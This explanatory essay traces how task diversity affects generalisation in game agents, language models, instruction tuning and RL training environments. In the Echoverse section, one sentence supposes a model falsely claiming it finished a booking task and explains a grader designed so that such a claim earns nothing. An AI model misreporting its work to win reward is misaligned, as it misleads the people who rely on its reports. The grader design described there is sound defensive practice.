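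Marcus was right about Gato. The Atari comparison shows that Gato gained breadth at the expense of depth, and the boxing result shows that training on many tasks did not help it learn a new game. De Freitas's forecast is harder to judge because his list included memory and new data as well as size. Larger models later gained most of what Gato lacked, but researchers trained them differently. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes an agent for games, robots and software interfaces that began as a language model already trained on text and images. It got its broad knowledge from that ordinary pretraining, then learned the control tasks, and it outperformed earlier generalist agents on many benchmarks.

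### Making tasks in bulk

Gato's 604 tasks were a lot for people to assemble but covered only a small part of what a person can do. In 2016, OpenAI had tried to get around this problem by using existing software. Its platform, Universe, let an agent see a program's screen and operate the program with a virtual keyboard and mouse, so in principle anything a person could do on a computer could become a training task. The first release had more than a thousand environments, including Atari games, browser games and small web tasks. OpenAI hoped to train a single agent that could use its experience in these environments to master unfamiliar ones quickly, and called that a major step towards general intelligence.

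By 2018 OpenAI had marked Universe as obsolete and was directing users to Gym Retro, a library of old console games. Universe ran programs over a remote connection in real time, so training could not go faster than the games did, and it often had to read the score off the screen. The deeper problem was that its agents started out not knowing what a button or a web form was. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on the project, said in 2025 that it had come far too early. An agent that presses keys and clicks at random almost never earns a reward on a web page, so it has nothing to learn from, and he thought the agents lacked the knowledge that language models later got from pretraining. The idea returned in the software environments where AI companies now train language models.

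A supply of tasks is useful only if practice on some of them helps with others. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), OpenAI researchers tested this in a very simple case with CoinRun, a game in the style of *Sonic the Hedgehog*. The agent starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. A program generates the levels, so researchers can make as many as they like and keep some for testing. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Agents trained on fewer than about 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on the ones they had practised. Some gap remained even at 16,000, and agents did best when trained on an unlimited supply of levels. In follow-up work with 16 similar games, OpenAI found that some needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap.

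These levels all had the same rules, controls and goal, so in terms of the tax example, they were like new clients rather than new kinds of return. Even so, the agents needed to train on thousands of levels. An agent trained on a few hundred had done something close to filling in Chollet's lookup table.

That finding has not held for every kind of system. *Witness* (2026) used RL to train agents on puzzle games that each had a fixed set of boards, then tested them on boards they had not seen. The agents also improved on the new boards, and the gap in performance between practised and new boards did not grow during training. It concluded that developers can stop worrying about the variety of levels and work on the variety of rules. Both the puzzles and the agents differ from those of 2018, so the comparison does not show which change explains the different result.

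DeepMind's XLand varied the rules as well. Each task in this simulated 3D world combined a landscape, a set of objects, sometimes other players, and a goal. A program assembled the goals from simple parts, such as holding one object or getting another near a coloured floor. The training process kept choosing tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent. Agents were trained in generations, and each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous one. Each agent in the final generation trained on about 3.4 million different tasks.

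*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) reports that the agents failed completely on only a small percentage of held-out tasks, and those tasks were impossible for people too. An agent could avoid complete failure with a low score, so this result is weaker than it sounds. A better result is that the agent made progress on hand-written tasks harder than the training ones after about half an hour of further training, while agents that started from scratch learned nothing in that time.

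AdA, which DeepMind published in 2023, adapted to new tasks with its weights fixed, so it did not need the further training. Its tasks had hidden rules, for instance that two objects turn into a third when they touch. The agent got several attempts at each task and remembered earlier attempts, so it could experiment in the first and use what it had found in the later ones. On 30 hand-written held-out tasks, it improved over a few minutes of play at a pace comparable to human players. This is much closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence than anything in the AlphaGo line, because the agent acquired a new skill from very little experience.

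However, it did so inside one simplified virtual world. All the tasks in XLand share the same physics, the same body and the same small vocabulary of goals, and a held-out task is a new arrangement of those parts. A generator of this kind can produce more tasks with almost no extra work, but only within the range its designers built in, so tax accounting, for example, would need another generator.

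*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) tested how the variety of training tasks affects transfer. The researchers kept a simulated world fixed, trained agents on more or fewer variants of a task, and then moved them to a second set of tasks. In an experiment on continuous movement, they measured transfer on a scale where 0 means no gap is left. The score rose from about −0.95 with one variant to about −0.5 with a thousand, closing roughly half of the gap. Agents with more varied training also began the second set with better estimates of how much reward to expect.

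### SIMA and SIMA 2

DeepMind's SIMA project, announced in 2024, moved from generated worlds to commercial video games. The first agent, SIMA 1, learned to follow short instructions like "Go to the campfire" by imitating people. Its only view of a game was the screen image, and it acted only through the keyboard and mouse. DeepMind reported that an agent trained on all the games except one did nearly as well on that game, on average, as an agent trained on it alone.

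Luo and colleagues found a flaw in this test. SIMA 1 used a ready-made network to interpret images, and DeepMind had fine-tuned that network on pictures from some of the games it later treated as unseen. Of the games treated as unseen, only *Goat Simulator 3* was left out of the fine-tuning, so only its result avoids this flaw.

SIMA 2 replaced most of this with Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, which also handles images. The SIMA Team (2025) fine-tuned Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Gemini, on a mixture of recorded human play and ordinary Gemini training data. The team also used a smaller set of examples, annotated by a larger Gemini model, to connect instructions and reasoning to actions. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on tasks whose outcomes a program could check. The training covered seven commercial games and three research environments.

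SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA 1's success rate on tasks in those ten settings and came close to the rate of experienced players with the same time limits. It came closest to the players in handling objects and interacting with the world, and did less well in combat and gathering resources. All the tests began from saved points that were not in the training data, but the maps, menus and items were familiar.

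DeepMind also kept some games out of training altogether, including *ASKA*, a Viking village-building game released in June 2024, and *Minecraft*, from which the team took 50 types of task. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points in each game. In *Minecraft*, SIMA 1 managed only two of the 50 types, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 managed 26. On a sample of the same tasks, people who played games but had never played these two succeeded about 19 percent of the time in *Minecraft* and 32 percent in *ASKA*.

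For the human figures, SIMA Team included only first attempts, because after two or three tasks a person had worked out the game and no longer counted as new to it. SIMA 2 starts its fourth task with the same weights as its first, and its memory covers only a short stretch of play. So it may match a newcomer for the first few minutes but fall well behind within an hour.

Combining Gemini with training on games appears to have worked much better than using either alone. Without training on games, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2 percent of the tasks in the ten training settings and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0 percent, even after the team had worked on the prompts. SIMA 1, which was trained on games but not built on a language model, did about half as well as SIMA 2.

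The split can't be exact, because SIMA 2 also had RL, an extra game and the annotated examples. To isolate Gemini's share, DeepMind would have had to give the same training to a network that hadn't been pretrained on text. Some abilities almost certainly came from Gemini, though. SIMA 2 followed instructions in French, German and Chinese although all its game training was in English, and when told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato" it went to the red one. Gemini's contribution also makes *Minecraft* an easier test. SIMA 2 hadn't been trained to play the game, but Gemini had already learned about it from the huge amount of writing online, so *ASKA* is the fairer test in this respect.

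The game training weakened some of Gemini's other abilities. After both stages, its score was 8 percent lower than the original model's on a coding test, 15 percent lower on competition mathematics and 20 percent lower on difficult science questions. SIMA Team call these reductions modest. They are small compared with the complete loss of conversation that other researchers have seen when they trained such models on actions alone, but a system meant to perform all cognitive tasks would not succeed if it lost a fifth of its science score each time it learned ten more games.

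To reduce the cost of adding games, DeepMind let the agent practise by itself. In *ASKA*, one Gemini model proposed tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored video of the attempts from 0 to 100. DeepMind then trained SIMA 2 on these scored attempts. On a fixed list of tasks, the agent went from passing fewer than a quarter to passing all of them, and its average score exceeded that of experienced human players. Because the same kind of model produced both the training scores and the final scores, some of the rise could reflect that model's scoring biases rather than better play. A separate check with a person giving instructions supports at least part of the improvement, since the trained agent got much further through the game than before and built a shelter within an hour.

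The team repeated the procedure in photorealistic worlds from Genie 3, a model that generates interactive scenes. Practice in city scenes also improved the agent on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes. This gain is evidence of transfer because, unlike in *ASKA*, the test scenes differed from the practice scenes. However, nearly all the tasks involved only finding something and walking to it.

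### Game agents in 2026

Several groups have since trained on far more games. *NitroGen* (2026) trained a model on 40,000 hours of online gameplay video from more than 1,000 games, using software to infer which buttons the players pressed. After further training on a game it had not seen, NitroGen succeeded up to 52 percent more often, in relative terms, than a model trained on that game from scratch. Like Gato's tests, this measures how much earlier training helps a model learn a new game, not whether it can play one without training on it first.

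*Game2Player* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automated the work of adding games. A coding agent takes a game from the web, finds the variables that record its state, and writes tasks with programs to check them. Two AI players then attempt every task and report faults, such as a key that does nothing or a score that never changes. The coding agent checks each report against the recording before repairing the fault. In this way, the researchers turned 568 games into environments with 3,436 tasks in total.

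In a test on 20 games, this cost about $21 per game in fees for the AI models. Writing a program that could play the game cost about $11 more, and each hour of recorded play then cost 13 cents. Adding a game this way is far cheaper than it was with Universe or with SIMA's human players. The quality depends on which model builds the game. The cheaper of two models implemented 72 percent of the tasks correctly, and the stronger one 94 percent. Drexler's model predicts this kind of saving, which comes from automating the builders' work rather than from transfer.

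Jiang and colleagues measured transfer separately. They trained a model with 9 billion parameters on 518 of the games and tested it on the other 50. On those games, its average progress through the tasks rose from 14.3 to 31.2 percent. On GameWorld, a set of 34 browser games that another team built, progress rose from 30.0 to 53.1 percent. No game in either test had appeared in this training.

Skill with the controls was part of what carried over. In one held-out platform game, the distance of a jump depends on how long the player holds a key. A smaller version of the model specified how long to hold the key on 1 percent of its key presses before training and 47 percent afterwards, and its progress in the game rose from 12 to 93 percent. This skill is useful in hundreds of games, but it is little help in learning the rules of a new one.

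A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose results Luo and colleagues summarise, trained models with 120 combinations of data volume, model size and variety of game worlds. More data improved play in the worlds the models had trained on, while more variety improved play in related worlds but did little for distant ones. Early in training, models improved in nearly all worlds as they learned to use the interface. Later gains were limited to familiar and related worlds.

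*How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) examined whether a model could learn how a new game behaves, rather than how to play it. Researchers trained models to predict the next frame in up to 20 games, then tested them on five others. For a similar amount of data, a few recordings from each of many games generally worked better than many recordings from a few games. But the benefit appeared only after the models had trained on 1,000 moves from the new game. Before that, no model predicted more than 3 percent of frames exactly. Broad experience helped the models learn a new game faster, but they still had to train on that game to predict it accurately. The evidence is thin because the study used only five test games and one training run.

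General-purpose models now outperform these specialised agents on unfamiliar games. On the 50 held-out games of Jiang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol made 62.7 percent progress, twice as much as the model trained on the other 518 games, while people playing for the first time made 69.4 percent. General-purpose models have also improved quickly. In April 2026, *GameWorld* (2026) reported that the best agents were far below a novice, who made 64.1 percent progress on its tasks. By November, GPT-6.1 Terra had reached 69.2 percent, although with a different setup for connecting the model to the game.

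These scores depend on the game pausing while a model decides what to do. The people played in real time. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in a test that Luo and colleagues describe, ran the same 100 small games both ways. GPT-6 Astra passed 75 percent of them with pauses and 9 percent without. Small models trained on games lose much less, so this training still helps with speed, even where it no longer produces the best decisions. In another comparison, an 8-billion-parameter game model dropped only 4.4 points when the game kept running and ended up ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, which dropped 34.5.

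It is also unclear how new any published game is to a model trained on much of the internet. Lowe and Keemink (2026) tested this with *Slay the Spire*, a card game that players have written about extensively. They consistently renamed every term in the game but kept the rules the same. According to Luo and colleagues, the results showed that part of the models' performance had depended on prior knowledge of the game. With that knowledge available, the best models matched the average human player but fell behind experts as runs got longer.

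## Language models: from GPT-1 to GPT-3 and instruction tuning

Language models provide the strongest evidence that widening one system's training can give it abilities nobody trained it for. Between 2018 and 2020, OpenAI pretrained a series of models on increasingly broad collections of text, and the later models could translate and answer questions without training on examples collected for those tasks. By contrast, Lenat's team had to write assertions for every new subject, and DeepMind needed a trained specialist for each of Gato's simulated control tasks. From 2021, Google researchers fine-tuned pretrained language models on many tasks at once and tested them on types of task left out of the fine-tuning.

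### From unpublished novels to the web

In 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues introduced GPT-1, a network with 117 million parameters, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They pretrained it on more than 7,000 unpublished books, in genres such as adventure, fantasy and romance, and then fine-tuned it separately for each test. It beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 datasets, covering question answering, sentiment, similarity of meaning and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). On a set of eight tests, its average score was 74.7 with pretraining and 59.9 without it. Pretraining on novels therefore helped it judge sentences from Wikipedia and government reports.

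GPT-1 still needed labelled examples for each test, and it did poorly when these were scarce. On one inference dataset with only 2,490 examples, it scored 56 percent, compared with 61.7 percent for an earlier model.

GPT-1 had a limited ability to perform tasks without fine-tuning when researchers reframed them as text prediction. To judge the sentiment of a sentence, they added the word "very" at the end and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" the higher probability. They devised similar methods for three other tasks. Performance on all four rose steadily during pretraining, although the model was not trained specifically for them.

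In the GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) set out to make this side effect the main method. Existing systems needed hundreds to thousands of examples to generalise well within a task. They argued that if each task counts as a single example of what tasks are like, a general system may need hundreds to thousands of tasks. The most ambitious projects until then had used 10 and 17, and the researchers doubted that people could build enough datasets by hand.

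They looked instead for text in which people happen to demonstrate tasks. One page in their collection quotes a man who hates the word "perfume" and finds it "somewhat better in French: 'parfum.'" A model that predicts the last word correctly has translated something. In mathematical terms, training for a single task estimates $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input})$, while a general system needs

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{task})$$

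Since ordinary language can state the task as well as the input, a model that predicts text well enough should learn this too.

The training text came from pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three "karma", roughly a score of other users' approval. This gave about 8 million pages, or 40 gigabytes. The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers did not fine-tune it for any test. Its results varied a great deal:

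- *Questions about a passage.* GPT-2 scored 55 on a scale where people score 89. This matched or beat three of four earlier systems that had trained on more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs.
- *Translation from French to English.* It scored 11.5, while the best system that had also learned without paired translations scored 33.5. The researchers had tried to filter out pages in other languages, and only about 10 megabytes of French remained.
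- *Summaries.* They put "TL;DR:", an internet abbreviation for "too long; didn't read", after a news article. The resulting summaries scored barely better than three random sentences from the article. Without the abbreviation the score dropped by 6.4 points, so the model had at least learned what the cue meant.
- *Factual questions.* It answered 4.1 percent correctly.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. About 60 percent of its training mixture came from a filtered copy of Common Crawl, a large archive of the web. The rest came from an expanded collection of web pages linked from Reddit, two sets of books and English Wikipedia.

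GPT-3 could also learn from examples in its prompt, which researchers call *in-context learning*. A user might write several English sentences with their French translations, add one more English sentence, and let the model generate the translation. The model's weights stay the same. Brown and colleagues tested the model with an instruction alone, with one example, and with as many examples as would fit in its context window, usually 10 to 100.

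| Test | GPT-2, no examples | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, many examples | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the last word of a passage | 63.2 | 76.2 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| Questions about a passage | 55 | 81.5 | 85.0 | over 90 |
| Trivia questions | not tested | 64.3 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Factual questions people typed into Google | 4.1 | 14.6 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| Choosing the right ending | not tested | 78.9 | 79.3 | 85.6 |

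Systems built or fine-tuned for the test outperformed GPT-3 in three of the five rows. GPT-3 also struggled with natural language inference and some kinds of reading comprehension. But fine-tuning typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task. GPT-3 was usually given 100 or fewer, all in the prompt, so adding a language task now only required writing a prompt.

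Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on some tasks that were unlikely to appear directly in its training text. It could unscramble words, do three-digit arithmetic, and use an invented word in a sentence after seeing its definition once. GPT-3 showed far more of this kind of behaviour than GPT-2, and Ngo's distinction between task-based and generalisation-based training depends on it.

### Wider text or larger models

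OpenAI changed several things at once between GPT-1 and GPT-2. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 had more than ten times the parameters of GPT-1 and was trained on more than ten times the data. The text was also more varied. One could separate the effects of variety and size by training four models, a small and a large network on narrow text and the same two on an equal amount of varied text.

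OpenAI's experiments come close to covering three of the four combinations of network size (small or large) and training data (novels or web pages). GPT-1 was a small network trained on novels. Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2 in four sizes on one set of web pages, and the smallest was the same size as GPT-1. OpenAI did not report training a network of GPT-2's full size on the novels alone.

The smallest GPT-2, trained on a wide range of text, predicted unfamiliar text well. It beat the previous records on 4 of 10 measures without training on any of the datasets used, and the largest GPT-2 beat them on 9. The wide range of text helped the smallest model little with factual questions. It did no better than a program that scored 1 percent by always giving the most common answer to each type of question, such as "who" or "where". The largest model answered 5.3 times as many questions correctly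 as the smallest.

The GPT-3 experiments show the effect of size more clearly, because Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each from the same mixture. Average scores across 42 benchmarks rose steadily with size when the prompt contained only an instruction, and rose faster when it contained examples. On a test of predicting a passage's last word, a format with worked examples raised the largest model's accuracy by about 10 points and lowered the smallest model's by almost 20. The smallest model therefore mostly lacked the ability to learn from the prompt, despite training on the same text.

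The contribution of the wider text is harder to judge, because GPT-1 and the smallest GPT-2 were mostly tested on different tasks, and the wider collection was also much bigger. Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-2 and now runs Anthropic, credits the breadth of the text. In an interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he uses this history to argue that broader reinforcement learning will generalise too.

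A model probably needs both size and varied training text. Novels contain few trivia facts and few translations, so a large network trained only on novels could hardly have matched GPT-3's scores on trivia and translation tests. The smallest GPT-2 had plenty of facts in its training text but could not recall them.

Once GPT-3 existed, trying a new language task took almost no extra work, but improving the model on all tasks by making it larger took a great deal of computing. The largest of the eight GPT-3 models had 1,400 times as many parameters as the smallest, and training it on the same number of tokens took very roughly 1,400 times as much computing.

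### Instruction tuning

GPT-3 was much worse at some tasks when the prompt held only an instruction. One possible reason is that web pages rarely consist of an instruction followed by a correct answer. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, tried to fix this by fine-tuning a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, a method they called *instruction tuning*. Their procedure was:

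1. Take 62 existing datasets and sort them into 12 types of task, such as translation, sentiment and reading comprehension.
2. Write ten instructions by hand for each dataset. A translation example might then begin "Please translate this sentence to French".
3. Hold out one entire type of task, and fine-tune a 137-billion-parameter language model on the other types.
4. Test the model on the type it has not practised, then repeat from the start with a different type held out.

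Holding out a whole type of task is a stricter test than holding out a single dataset, since a model trained on one inference dataset has already practised inference. Wei and colleagues also held out closely related tasks, for example leaving out datasets on recognising paraphrases when they tested inference.

The tuned model, FLAN, did better than the same model without tuning on most held-out datasets. It also beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when both received only an instruction. That count uses the wording of each instruction that worked best in preliminary tests.

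Wei and colleagues then varied the number of task types used for tuning from one to seven. The average score on three held-out types rose as they added more, although adding sentiment made almost no difference. The score had not levelled off at seven. By the definitions used earlier, this improvement is positive transfer between domains.

The model's gains on held-out tasks came partly from a learned tendency to follow instructions. When the researchers tuned it on the same examples without instructions, it did substantially worse on those tasks. Tuning also gave little benefit where instructions were redundant, as in finishing an incomplete sentence. FLAN beat the untuned model on only three of seven such tasks. Tuning took less than 2 percent as many training steps as pretraining. Much of the gain probably came from making existing abilities easier to use, though the experiments can't separate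 this from newly learned skill.

Instruction tuning helped the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but made models with 8 billion or fewer worse at held-out tasks. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning about 40 tasks may have used up the smaller models' capacity. They also mention one team that obtained gains with 11 billion parameters and another that did so with 140 million when the prompt also included examples, so the 8 billion figure is not a general limit.

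Google later increased the number of tasks to 1,836. In *The Flan Collection* (2023), researchers tuned each of five sizes of T5, another Google language model, on random subsets of 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 tasks, and then on the full collection. Some tasks were in every subset, so the researchers could also see how performance on a practised task changed as more tasks were added.

On held-out tasks, performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tasks:

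$$\text{score} \approx a + b \log_2 n$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks, and each doubling adds the same amount, $b$. All model sizes except the smallest kept improving up to the full collection, but each additional task helped much less as the collection grew. Moving from 100 tasks to 200 helps as much as moving from 800 to 1,600. The range from 8 to 1,836 tasks covers nearly eight doublings, so achieving the same improvement again would take about 420,000 tasks if the pattern continued. People could not write that many datasets by hand at a reasonable cost, and nobody knows whether the pattern would hold at that scale.

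On tasks the models had trained on, performance peaked at around 200 training tasks and then declined. Liao and colleagues' Average Trap predicts this kind of decline, because one set of parameters has to handle more and more tasks. Larger models peaked later and declined less, which suggests that extra capacity reduces the problem.

The survey *Large Language Models* (2024) reports that tuning on the full collection of 1,836 tasks also improved a much larger model, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, raising its average score by 9.4 percent.

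### Why many tasks can produce a general method

A network trained on a thousand tasks could respond to a new one by finding the most similar task it remembers, or by working out the new task from the examples it is given. These two responses are hard to tell apart in a language model, so Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used a problem simple enough that they could calculate exactly what each response would be.

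Each task has a hidden list of eight numbers, $\mathbf{w}$. The network sees up to 16 examples, each with an input $\mathbf{x}$ (also eight numbers) and an output

$$y = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x} + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. It must predict the output for the next input. Raventós and colleagues drew $M$ hidden lists at random and trained a transformer, the type of network behind the GPT models, on those tasks only. They then tested it on freshly drawn lists, without changing its weights.

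A *memoriser* behaves as if the $M$ training tasks were the only ones that exist. It checks how well each remembered list fits the examples so far and takes a weighted average:

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}}_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, \mathbf{w}^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \left(y_j - \mathbf{w}^{(i)\top}\mathbf{x}_j\right)^2\right)$$

The weights $p_i$ add up to 1, and a list that fits badly gets almost none of the total.

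A *general solver* allows for any list of numbers, with values near zero more likely. For the distribution the researchers used, the best such method is ridge regression, a standard statistical technique:

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}}_{\text{ridge}} = \left(X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1}X^{\top}\mathbf{y}$$

Here the rows of $X$ are the example inputs, $\mathbf{y}$ holds the outputs, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

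The difference is easy to see with one hidden number instead of eight. Suppose training included only two tasks, with $w = 1$ and $w = -1$. A new task has $w = 2$, and, ignoring noise, the examples are $x = 1, y = 2$ and $x = 2, y = 4$. The squared errors for $w = 1$ are $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$, and for $w = -1$ they are $3^2 + 6^2 = 45$. The memoriser gives essentially all the weight to $w = 1$, so for $x = 3$ it predicts 3. The correct answer is 6. Ridge regression estimates

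$$\hat{w} = \frac{1 \times 2 + 2 \times 4}{1^2 + 2^2 + 0.25} = \frac{10}{5.25} \approx 1.90$$

and predicts 5.71. More examples would bring it closer to 6, but the memoriser would stay at 3 forever. The memoriser wins, however, on a task from training:

| Prediction for $x = 3$ | Trained task, $w = 1$ | New task, $w = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 3 | 6 |
| Memoriser | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| General solver | 2.86 | 5.71 |

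With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the memoriser. It was nearly perfect on those tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions gradually moved towards those of ridge regression.

To find a threshold, Raventós and colleagues trained the network longer on the same set of tasks. When the set was small, longer training brought the network closer to the memoriser. Above a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, it brought the network closer to the general solver. Just above this threshold, the network did as well as ridge regression even on new tasks halfway between two training tasks.

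This is surprising because the network learned a method that did slightly worse on its training tasks than memorising them would have, though far better on other tasks. Imprecise memorisation does not explain the result either. The researchers built a version that memorised the training tasks imprecisely and tuned the imprecision to work as well as possible on new tasks, but the network still did better. They suspect that something in the training process favours the general method, but they have not identified it.

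The regression network starts out much like Chollet's lookup table, but it begins to generalise when enough tasks are added. If language models behave similarly, the two versions of the proposal are connected, because builders who only intend to cover more tasks could eventually get a system that generalises.

The threshold depended on the length of the lists and the size of the network. With lists of 8, 16 and 32 numbers, it was roughly $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$ tasks. It only doubled each time, while the number of possible tasks grew exponentially, so the network needed to train on a shrinking fraction of them. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, perhaps because it could not memorise as much. This does not contradict FLAN, where only large models benefited from tuning. FLAN's models had already learned from a huge amount of text, and the experiment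 tested whether tuning on a few dozen tasks would improve or damage the abilities they already had.

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, had found a similar change in networks that classify images. They made thousands of tasks from a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they scrambled the pixels with a fixed random transformation and shuffled which label went with which digit. The network saw a series of scrambled images with their labels and had to label the next one. In a new task, it could not know what any label meant until it had seen some examples.

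With few training tasks, the networks memorised every task, and the examples they were given did not improve their performance. With more tasks, they used the examples to identify which training task they had been given. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, they learned from the examples in tasks that were not part of their training.

After training only on digits, a network could also learn to classify pictures of clothing from the examples it was shown, and did so as well as a network trained on clothing. With 99 examples, its accuracy was 62 percent, compared with 51 percent for a network that learned the clothing task by ordinary training on the same examples. On small colour photographs, its accuracy was only 19 percent, while random guessing would get 10 percent.

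For comparison, Kirsch and colleagues trained networks that saw one image at a time. The number of tasks these networks could memorise grew in proportion to their size, but they never generalised. A network must hold the examples in memory to learn a new task on the spot, and the size of this memory limited performance more than the number of parameters did.

More recent work has found that task variety also matters outside toy problems. For example, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, found that robots trained on more varied tasks did better on unseen ones.

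### How new the held-out tasks were

FLAN's fine-tuning excluded the held-out tasks, but its pretraining text may have included them. The web contains translations, summaries, exam questions and arguments about whether one statement follows from another, so a model could have been trained on a held-out type of task thousands of times, in some form, before fine-tuning began.

Exact copies of test questions in the training text seem to be a minor problem. Radford and colleagues found that, on average, 3.2 percent of the eight-word sequences in common test sets also appeared in GPT-2's training text. Removing the affected questions from the last-word test lowered GPT-2's accuracy only from 63.2 to 62.9 percent. OpenAI tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some in. Brown and colleagues estimated that these made little difference on most tests, and they marked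 or dropped the results that might have been affected.

It is harder to rule out that the test tasks merely resemble tasks in the training data. Brown and colleagues leave open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. If it mostly recognises tasks, then training on web text has covered many of them with very little effort, but the method should work badly for jobs that leave little written trace. Ngo's example of a chief executive is one such job, because people publish the speeches and the results but seldom the reasoning behind each hiring decision. GPT-3's results with invented words and scrambled letters are evidence of something more than recognition, but those tasks are small, self-contained exercises.

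The controlled experiments avoid this problem because the researchers know exactly which tasks the networks were trained on. But the tasks in each experiment all belong to one simple family. A new regression task differs from the old ones only in its eight hidden numbers, so in the tax example it is more like a new client than a new kind of return. The 8,192 image tasks all came from one set of digits.

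For the same reason, we can't use either threshold to estimate how many tasks a system would need before it could do most human work. The regression threshold changed with the size of the network and the length of the lists, and human jobs vary in far more ways than a list of eight numbers does. It also isn't clear what to count. *The Flan Collection* treats every task as equal, although two sentiment datasets add less variety than a sentiment dataset and a translation dataset. Raventós and colleagues say that researchers do not yet know how to divide ordinary text into tasks or measure its diversity. Without such a measure, nobody can say whether a language model is above or below such a threshold, or whether different areas of work each have their own.

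## Training environments for software and office work, 2024 to 2026

The web is full of finished reports and spreadsheets but has few records of how people made them. Since 2024, AI companies have tried to make up for this by buying or building environments where language models practise such work through reinforcement learning. This is the largest attempt so far to widen one system's range of tasks step by step.

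The current wave began in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program could check. Barber and Denain, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, write that laboratories then moved on to office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and making pivot tables. The laboratories use copies of websites and programs for this training, including Airbnb, Excel, Slack and the Bloomberg terminal.

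Mathematics and code came first partly because tasks were easy to get. A mathematics problem needs only a question and an answer. Coding tasks can come from GitHub, a site where programmers store code and record every change. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes an automated process that finds a past bug fix, restores the code as it was before, and asks the model to fix the bug. The programmers' own tests grade the result. A task is valid only if some test fails without the human fix, and the fix makes the failing tests pass without breaking others. This and other filters reduced 450,000 proposed changes to 21,336 tasks. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

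Office work has no equivalent archive. For example, no public site stores thousands of companies' accounts with tests of whether they were done correctly. So builders of training environments have to make the software, data, tasks and graders, much as IBM needed doctors to supply the judgements for its cancer adviser.

### From a prompt to a change in the weights

*Echoverse* describes twelve training environments built by Pandya, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft Research. One of them, EchoStay, imitates a website for holiday lodgings. A task there might be to book a particular flat for three guests from 10 to 14 March.

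1. A program makes a fresh copy of EchoStay's database, so that earlier attempts can't affect this one.
2. The model receives the instruction, looks at the page, and clicks and types until it declares itself finished or has taken 50 turns.
3. A program lists what has changed in the database. A second language model compares the changes with the correct booking and gives the attempt a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. It sees neither the screen nor the first model's account of what it did, so a false claim of success earns nothing.
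4. The model makes eight attempts in total, and training compares the reward $R_i$ of each one with the average:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} R_j$$

5. Training then changes the weights $\theta$ in proportion to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{8} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the series of actions in attempt $i$, and $p_\theta(a_i)$ is the probability that the model takes them. If three attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.375. Training then makes the actions in each successful attempt more likely ($A_i = 0.625$) and those in each failed attempt less likely ($A_i = -0.375$).

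This simplified version leaves out a second reward. One score at the end gives little information about which of fifty actions helped, so another model also checks whether each action had a useful effect.

When all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the final result. Pandya and colleagues therefore kept only tasks that the model had solved one, two or three times in four trial attempts. The people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 percent. At 2 percent, a model has a 15 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 8 attempts and a 73 percent chance in 64, so harder tasks need more attempts and therefore more computing. Once a model succeeds at a task about 70 percent of the time, a laboratory might discard the task and look for a harder one, so laboratories need a continuing supply of tasks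 even within one domain.

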